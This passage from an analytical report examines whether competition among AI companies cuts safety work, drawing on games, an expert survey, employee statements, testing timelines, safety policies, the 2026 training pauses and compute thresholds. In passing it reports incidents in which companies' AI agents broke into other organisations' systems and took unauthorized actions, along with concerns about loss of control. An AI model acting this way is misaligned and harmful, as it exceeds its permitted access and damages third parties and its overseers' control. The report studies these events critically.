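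Players disagreed about whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

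This fits the models, in which a race becomes more dangerous as coming second becomes worse. It does not show that the belief produced the advice, because a player who already favoured a hard line might adopt the belief to defend it. Predd and colleagues could test whether it did by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups, in their briefing, that intelligence analysts expect the first country's lead to last, and telling the other half that the analysts expect other countries to catch up within months.

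The scenario also fixes in advance much of what a real government would have to find out. It includes a determined rival and a deadline, and there is no Chinese team that could slow down if the Americans did. Players did question the claims they were given, and they wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a company or foreign programme really had what it claimed. The script probably affected this wish less than it affected their choice between racing and negotiating, because players on both sides of that choice needed the same information.

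### From players to executives and officials

The online players made thousands of recorded choices with known payoffs, but they had at most a few pounds at stake and no company to run. RAND's players are much more like the people who would advise a president, but they recommend policies in a conversation and face no consequences if they are wrong. It is hard to tell which way these differences bias the results. An executive has far more to lose than a player does, both from a catastrophe and from coming second. Executives also have boards, lawyers and safety staff who can object, and unlike the online players, they can talk to their rivals.

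The experiment weakens the reassuring argument that people will avoid a danger if they understand it and would bear it themselves. The players had passed a test on the rules and could see their own risk, yet those in the 90% group still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This makes it plausible that executives would accept serious risks for a large prize, but it does not show that having a rival would lead them to do so.

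A better experiment would randomly assign pairs of players either to race as before or to play under a common rule that allowed Unsafe only in rounds when both players voted for it. For half the pairs in each group, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings. Comparing the racing pairs with the pairs under the common rule would directly measure the effect of racing, and comparing the two halves would show whether people race less when they could endanger the other player's earnings.

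Researchers could run this game with online workers and then with managers from technology companies and officials who work on AI. If the groups behaved alike, results from online workers, who are cheaper to recruit, would deserve more weight. Even then, researchers could not infer from the size of an effect in a twenty-minute game how many weeks of testing a company would give up to release its model before a rival.

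## What experts, employees and executives say about the pressure

Executives, employees and outside experts have described competitive pressure. Their accounts are much closer to real decisions than a paid game is, but many of the speakers have a stake in what others believe about them.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. Only nine of the 272 worked for a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable models.

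The researchers defined competitive dynamics as an AI "race" in which developers or state-like actors rapidly develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table shows the five of the 24 risks with the highest average severity if nothing changes.

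| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Competitive dynamics tied for first place on severity. Its score was about midway between "substantial" harm, such as up to 99 deaths, and "severe" harm, such as up to a million deaths. But when all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, it was not among the five most popular choices. The difference may arise because people who specialise in a risk worry about it more.

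The definition already includes the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. An expert who doubted this could only show it by rating the race as low in severity. The ratings show how much harm the experts expect from racing, but they don't help estimate how much safety work developers drop because of it.

Experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half when they assumed pragmatic efforts, compared with about two fifths for the three risks in the table that stayed above 10%. Experts may therefore think racing is easier to fix. However, the second scenario assumes that companies and governments make these efforts, and competition discourages them from doing so if they are racing. The researchers also described the efforts only briefly, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

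For nearly all 24 risks, the experts assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers warn that competition could weaken both groups, because it puts careful developers at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to lobby for looser rules.

In their written comments, the experts disagreed somewhat about how much competition constrains companies. One expected market forces to push companies into releasing models that the companies privately thought would probably do great harm, and believed the same kind of thing had happened in the car and chemical industries. Another thought there were "very easy things" the industry could do to make the race less intense. For instance, developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to set minimum standards and police each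 other. This would be in their own interest, because one developer's disaster could turn the public against all of them. This expert was less confident about races between states. If companies do have such easy options, their claim that rivals leave them no choice is weaker.

A third expert changed their scores after reading the others' comments and deciding that quite severe harms could be traced to competition. Delphi studies are meant to allow this, but the final ratings are therefore not 68 independent opinions. The panel also included volunteers, who may be more worried than other experts. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The 16.6% figure is better evidence of serious concern among specialists than of the chance of a catastrophe.

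### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. They warned that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

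The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied it on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). The statement's site later showed 1,171, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by 30 July. In the 28 July copy, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so the list is a poor guide to what a typical employee of these companies thinks. It also does not show why others did not sign.

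The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported, so the signatories were not defying their employers. The statement also did not ask any company to slow down yet, so signing required very little of a company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of one later. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces OpenAI's response, which likewise said only that the world might need pacing "at some point in the future".

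### What the signatories disagreed about

akrolsmir also copied 70 personal comments, and these differ widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might become urgent in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis.

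People at AI companies also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Stephanie Chan of Google named antitrust law and competition as obstacles to coordination. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, worried that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands.

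Some signatories were more concerned about the race between countries than the race between companies. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American companies could coordinate, perhaps quite easily, and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google believed China was willing to work together on safety. If Zhao is right, American companies could relieve at least part of the pressure between them on their own. The statement mentions "each company—and country" in a single sentence and does not distinguish between the two races.

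Few of the comments describe what competition does inside a company. Hadfield had seen the pace of AI put pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. Jon Wolverton of Google felt that competition forced AI companies to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained that safety gets brief, well-intentioned attention before everyone returns to the race. These remarks come closest to direct testimony that competition reduces safety work, but none of the three mentions a test that a company shortened or a release it brought forward, so outsiders have no specific incident to check.

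### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

Executives had made similar statements at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could "get this right". Amodei said he would prefer that too. When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he replied, "I think so." Both said they could not slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Hassabis thought a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei doubted anyone could enforce an agreement.

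Amodei blamed the race between countries in particular. In a quotation published by the podcast The AI Daily Brief, he said he could not slow down because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". This might explain why an American company would refuse a pause of several years, but it does less to explain why American companies could not agree to use part of any lead they have over China for safety work.

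Eight months later, the Treasury gave the same reason for refusing a pause: "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Executives were waiting for governments to arrange a slowdown, while the US government said China's unwillingness ruled one out. People in a real race would say these things, but so would people who wanted to keep going and preferred to blame someone else.

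The remarks at Davos may also have had a commercial motive. Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war* noted that Hassabis and Amodei praised each other on stage, and its writer came away thinking that the industry had decided to gang up on OpenAI. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that its competitors were trying to position themselves against the front-runner. Lehane had his own reasons to dismiss the remarks, but two executives who wanted to look more responsible than OpenAI might well have made them.

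Hassabis had voiced his concern before Davos. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He has also continued to compete hard. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), a few weeks after Davos. He can race and still wish that everyone would slow down. But someone who mainly wanted to win would race just as hard, so his conduct does not show which motive is stronger.

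### When to believe that rivals forced a decision

Insiders know things that outsiders have to guess, such as how much time their testers had and how close they thought the nearest rival was. If an insider honestly reports being afraid of being overtaken, that is good evidence that the pressure exists.

Testimony about competitive pressure is weaker evidence of what the pressure caused than of whether it exists. An executive who says "our rivals force us" is making a claim about what the company would have done without rivals, which the executive has never seen. The claim is also a convenient excuse for choices the company might have made anyway, for revenue or prestige. The remedy usually proposed is a limit on all developers, which could benefit companies that are already ahead.

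Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed "Pacing the Frontier", rejects this suspicion. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere, and that critics may look for ulterior motives because the alternative is so disturbing. He is in a good position to judge his colleagues' honesty, but people can sincerely believe an explanation that excuses them, and he doesn't know most of the signatories.

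People have more reason to believe a speaker is sincere if the speaker gives something up, as an employee would by resigning over the pace of development and forfeiting valuable shares. But someone could resign because AI seemed too dangerous, whether or not competition had reduced the company's safety work. To provide evidence about competition, the employee would also have to describe what the company cut and why.

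A promise to slow down if others do commits an executive to little when the condition is almost impossible to meet. Hassabis would probably never have to act on his answer about a pause that every company and country joined. If he had offered to delay a specific model by three months provided that OpenAI and Anthropic did the same, they could have accepted, and he would then have had to delay the model or publicly break his word. An executive who sincerely feels trapped by two or three rivals should welcome such an offer. One who refuses it would have to explain which other competitor made it too risky.

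Comparing what a company says when it is ahead with what it says when it is behind would also help show why it supports limits. If it wants them only to protect its lead, it should lose interest after a rival overtakes it, but if it fears the race itself, it should still support them, including limits that would let weaker competitors catch up.

If a company is hurrying because of its rivals, it should take more time when the pressure eases, for example after a competitor postpones a launch. If it keeps to the same schedule, either it would have hurried anyway or it does not expect the delay to last. Companies can sometimes stop without waiting for others. Altman said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported. The pause shows that competition had not made stopping impossible, although OpenAI might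 not be able to sustain a long pause outside an emergency.

Internal messages written before a decision would be more persuasive than explanations given afterwards. If a manager wrote that testing had to end on Friday because a rival was launching on Monday, and a tester objected, neither would have been writing to persuade the public.

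## What companies did under competitive pressure

A company can hurry for reasons other than competition, so a case counts as racing only if a rival's position changed the company's decision. Internal messages could settle this, but few become public. Outsiders mostly have to judge from what the company cut, what insiders say about the reason, and whether another explanation fits equally well.

A company that delays a model's release has resisted competitive pressure only if it could have released the model sooner and had something to lose by waiting.

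### Testing time at OpenAI

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The report is better evidence that testing was rushed than that competition with Google was the reason. The date looks like an attempt to get ahead of Google, but a fixed launch date puts pressure on testers whatever the reason for choosing it.

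The evidence from the following year is stronger. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times talked to eight people familiar with the testing and wrote that testers now had days instead of months. It linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. These people were close to the work, and several described the same change. But they were anonymous, and testers can see how much time they have more easily than why managers don't give them more.

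A few days later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that contains its capability thresholds, gave a different reason for changing the company's tests. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training and so release them more often, and that it wanted automated tests to suit "a faster cadence of model deployment". It runs these tests on every model the policy covers. It conducts longer investigations, which may include expert attacks on the model or studies in a biology laboratory, periodically or when its internal Safety Advisory Group requests them.

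Automation could shorten testing without making it worse. Questions that experts spent weeks putting to a model by hand might run overnight. But automation would not speed up a laboratory study, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI's reason explains how it could release models more often, but not why it chose to. Competition remains a plausible motive, as does revenue.

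OpenAI could find out how much the shorter testing process misses by giving a separate team several months to test a model that has already passed it. If that team found nothing important, shortening the process would have done little harm, even if OpenAI had done it because of a rival.

### Safety documents that came late

Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and what they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later.

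A late card is weak evidence of racing. The company may have finished the tests and left the writing until after the launch, and neither company said that a competitor had set its schedule. A late card still does some harm, because people start using the model before outsiders can examine the tests. Competition would be a more likely explanation if a company regularly published on time when its rivals were quiet and late when they were about to launch, but two cases are too few to look for that pattern.

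In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an index in which outside experts graded seven companies' safety practices. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The experts relied heavily on what companies disclosed, so a secretive company could score badly even if it tested its models well. The spread of grades still suggests that competition doesn't fully explain the differences in safety practices, since all of these companies faced a lot of it. xAI and Meta may have cut more because they were trying to catch up with the leaders, and their owners may also have cared less about this kind of safety work. To separate these explanations, the experts would have to grade the same company before and after its position relative to its competitors changed.

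### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to change the safeguards it requires of itself in response to a competitor. It may do so in an area of capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be more protective.

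*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the policy, mentions only a rival that releases such a system, but under the policy itself, developing one is enough. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI required 80 of itself, and a careless rival released a comparable model at 30. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could drop to 31. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, but the two could not then push each other below 30, because each must stay above the developer it is responding to. The clause therefore prevents companies that adopt it from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to one another. It also lets the least careful company in the industry set the limit for the others, so if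 that company dropped to 10, they could drop to 11.

OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model gives it, so strong safeguards on one model prevent little when an equally capable model lacks them. Polborn's model rests on the same assumption, that the danger depends only on the developer with the weakest safeguards. The assumption fits loss of control much less well. If a rival's model is prone to act against its developer's wishes, that does not make OpenAI's model any safer, and weakening the controls on OpenAI's model would add a second source of danger. But the clause covers all of the framework's categories, including AI systems that speed up AI research, where loss of control is a central worry.

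OpenAI also considers rivals, less conspicuously, in its ordinary reviews of whether safeguards are sufficient. In these reviews, its Safety Advisory Group takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The three conditions do not apply here. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so readers might learn that a rival's conduct had been decisive, but the company may summarise or redact what it publishes.

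OpenAI does not appear to have publicly announced using the clause. The clause is therefore evidence that OpenAI foresaw competition weakening its safeguards and planned for it, but not that this has happened. A rival's late or missing safety document also makes the clause harder to apply properly, because OpenAI would have less information for confirming how well the rival's model was protected.

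### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with promises that depend partly on its lead over competitors. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the 2023 commitment in an August 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

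The role of competition is clearer here than in the testing reports, because Anthropic wrote it into the policy itself. It is harder to establish how much the change reduced safety, because that would require a model that the 2026 policy allowed and the 2023 pledge would have blocked.

Anthropic might have wanted to drop the pledge even without close rivals. It had committed to stop at a fixed level of ability, but found that its tests could no longer clearly rule out that a model had reached that level. An unconditional pledge would have forced it either to pause on ambiguous evidence or to interpret the evidence generously. This difficulty would justify rewriting the threshold, but it does not explain why the new promise depends on the size of the lead.

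The 2026 policy also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals. In February 2026, Anthropic set one of these goals, which was to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 for finding ways past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounty programmes that ran from April to September.

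Anthropic finished this piece of safety work early in a year of intense competition, which counts against the idea that rivalry crowds out all such work. But the company chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it can change its goals along the way. A roadmap like this adds safety work without limiting speed. In Gan's model, companies required to do more safety research respond by racing harder if their speed is not limited.

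### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped part of their work in response. The table also includes a later delay at Anthropic that did not follow an incident.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
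|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | An incident, and the abilities of its coming model Astra |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Incidents |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | An incident |
| OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September | Safety concerns among its researchers |
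| Anthropic | First training stage of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of safety |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. It also moved its safety research to the more secure systems first and left much other work waiting, whereas a company concerned only with speed would have moved that other work first.

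Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety, but thezvi observed that OpenAI did not want an extended pause and that Sam Altman still intended to release Astra soon. OpenAI had slowed the training of later models more than the launch of the next one.

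Anthropic's pause affected more of its business. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, dated the pause to the weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. Summing up both companies' efforts, Axios wrote that "neither is stopping".

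Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he is unlikely to have meant the delay to promote a wider slowdown. But Meta had also had an incident of its own in August.

### Restraint after an incident

These pauses show that companies can stop despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will hold back before something goes wrong. After an incident, even a firm that cared only about profit might well stop for two weeks. Customers may leave, prosecutors and legislators begin to scrutinize the company, and engineers learn that the systems they use for training cannot contain the models. In his letter, Sanders called the attack by OpenAI's model a clear violation of federal law and warned that the Senate would act if the companies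 did not.

The incidents also made pausing less of a competitive disadvantage, because they affected several leading companies within weeks of each other. When OpenAI paused in August, it had less reason to fear that Anthropic would overtake it, since Anthropic was repairing its own systems. For a short time, the incidents worked a little like a common rule, though the companies had not agreed to one and nobody could enforce it.

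Outsiders proposed less flattering explanations for the August slowdown. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) suggested that the leading companies might want to shut out competitors, save money before selling shares to the public, or hide a shortage of computing power, or that they might really be afraid of what they had built. A training pause does not by itself hinder competitors, although it could help a company argue for rules that do. A desire to save money is hard to reconcile with expensive new monitoring. A shortage of computing power could explain why the largest run waited, but not why OpenAI cut off its models' access to tools right after the incident. The timing best fits a response to the incidents, which would have given a company reason for both fear and embarrassment.

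Close observers disagreed about the companies' situation. In comments that thezvi collected, Samuel Hammond wrote that the companies felt locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that they were in one. He thought the situation was so dangerous that no one at a leading company should be doing capabilities research, and he believed that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. thezvi did not go that far but was less sure than two weeks earlier.

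Hammond and Irving could both be describing Fudenberg and Koh's model, at different levels of hazard. At moderate levels, each firm races if it expects the other to race, which is Hammond's trap. Above the upper cutoff, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, as Irving argues. An accident can suddenly raise a company's estimate of the hazard above that cutoff, even if its rivals behave as before. If that happened in the summer of 2026, competitive pressure could have been strong before the pauses and could have returned once the company believed it had fixed the problem.

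OpenAI's next pause is consistent with that. The company stopped training its most capable models in September, had teams of its own agents attack its defences, and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Eleven days might have been enough, or the company might have been in a hurry to resume. A firm with no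 competitors could have waited for the outside check without losing much.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like restraint under competition. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports, in a list of the year's events, that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns about the model. OpenAI said that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The company held back a product that it had built and could have sold. But it did so during the September pause, under close public attention, when another incident would have been especially damaging, so the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been in a quiet month.

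### Whether rivals used the time

If competition works as the models assume, a pause should give rivals an opening. To find out whether they took it, we would need to know what they had planned before the pause, but the public record contains only what they released. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted at the end of November that Anthropic had kept releasing AI models in recent months, including updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable. Those releases may have gained it customers while OpenAI was held up, but they do not establish that Anthropic sped up, since a model released in September has usually been in preparation for months.

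The summer and September pauses were too short to show much about how rivals respond to restraint. A rival could hardly have reorganised a large training run within 11 days, and would not have known on the first day how long the pause would last. In Gan's result, one company's restraint leads the others to slow down somewhat, but that restraint lasts through the whole period of danger, so a two-week pause does not test the result.

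Some large companies have apparently chosen not to compete for first place. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said publicly that they were content to let others lead, although both companies still had teams working on advanced models. Each company is also a large investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, their enmity is low because they profit when someone else wins. Siegler adds that it is easier for a company to be relaxed about the frontier when it is not there. Their choice suggests that the pressure to race is weaker for a company with a stake in its rivals, but it does not show how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave.

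### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its files from theft. This is the closest case to restraint under competition, because the obvious alternative explanation for the summer pauses does not apply to it.

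Amodei stressed the competitive disadvantage of a delay, writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or about a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. The company committed in its policy to delay only under fairly narrow conditions, and Amodei did not claim in that passage to have met them, so the company seems to have done more than it had committed to.

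Along with the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them from the teams that build the models. Scripps News added that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei was prepared to extend the training delay if he was not satisfied by January. He spoke of costly delays, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he had claimed more generally that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) gives a mixed verdict on this record, saying that the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing,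 sometimes does not do the right thing, and sometimes acts because others force it to.

Anthropic was under intense public scrutiny even without an incident. On 19 November, the day it started trading on the stock market, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months. A delay was a good answer to all these critics, and it came as Amodei was asking Congress for a law on advanced AI.

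Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the six-week delay, Nolan reported. If shareholders had believed that the delay would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, the price should have fallen. They may have thought that a safer model would sell better or that regulation would favour Anthropic. They may also have paid little attention to the delay, since the share price was already swinging widely. The company's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion. One morning's trading cannot show which of these explanations is right, but it does not support the claim that the stock market compels AI companies to hurry.

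The competitive pressure may also have been lower than usual. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that a company that wants to build AI safely before someone else builds it unsafely should go neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. In his view, OpenAI's safety problems had already delayed it by about as much that autumn, and Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to copy. If he is right, Anthropic could take six extra weeks in November without falling too far behind, which it could not have done in the spring. The delay would then be further evidence that rivals' positions affect how much time a company takes, in this case by letting it be more cautious.

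How much the decision delayed Anthropic is also uncertain. Another commenter, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have recently finished the first stage of training for one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. A third replied that a whistleblower could expose anyone who used such a public statement as cover. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller research projects continued and would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. An evaluator with access to the company could compare its training schedule from before the decision with records of what its computers did between November and January.

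## Whether thresholds encourage development up to the line

A threshold can change what developers do before they reach it as well as after. A developer may stop just below it to avoid the duties that apply above it. Developers may also race up to it, because they have no duties until they reach it. Or they may all treat it as the place to stop, which would help them restrain one another, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when they pace along a safety level.

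Models will cluster just below a threshold whether developers are avoiding the duties that apply above it or treating it as a shared stopping point. A developer that only wants to avoid the duties will cross the line once a larger model is worth more to it than the cost of complying, so the leading developers will be well above the line. If the line is a shared stopping point, the leading developers will be in the cluster too. Today's legal compute thresholds attach duties to larger models but leave developers free to train them.

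### Who gains by stopping short

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, model firms in France, where many labour rules start at 50 workers. Each manager compares the best profit with fewer than 50 workers to the best profit with 50 or more, after paying the cost of the rules. The same comparison applies to AI developers facing a compute threshold.

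Suppose the value of a model rises with the square root of its training computation, and that training costs $10 million per 10^25 FLOP. The square root is invented, but the price follows Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, who put the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million. If a developer would choose computation *x* without any rule and instead stops at the line *N*, with both measured in units of 10^25 FLOP, it loses

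$10 million × (√*x* − √*N*)².

A developer stops at the threshold if the loss from giving up a larger run is smaller than the fixed cost of the duties. The table shows the largest run that a developer would give up to stay there.

| Cost of the duties | Line at 10^25 FLOP | Line at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 |
| $1 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| $10 million | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

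Even cheap duties hold back developers whose best model size is just above the threshold, because they lose very little by training a slightly smaller model. Leading developers would lose much more by staying below it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. On these assumptions, a developer planning a run of that size would give up $334 million by stopping at 10^25 and $131 million by stopping at 10^26.

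Competition makes stopping short of a threshold even less attractive. A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would lose about $500,000 by stopping at the lower threshold, so it would stop there to avoid duties costing $1 million. If the smaller model also lost it $600,000 worth of customers to a rival, stopping would cost about $1.1 million, and the developer would cross the threshold.

A fixed compliance cost also creates a range just above the threshold in which no developer trains a model. If the duties cost $10 million, that range runs from 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that would otherwise increase its training compute steadily will stay at the threshold for a time and then jump past the range. The models it skips might have given testers an early warning.

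In this calculation, a developer that would have stayed below the line anyway trains the same model, so the threshold gives it no new reason to hurry. When developers approach the line without regulation, the danger lies more in when they start safety work. In the earlier example of three nearly level developers, safeguards took twenty weeks and the closest rival was three weeks behind. A developer that started the safeguards only after crossing would face the full delay when it would do the most harm to its position. By starting twenty weeks before it expected to cross, it could have had the safeguards ready and still released first.

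### French firms and American banks

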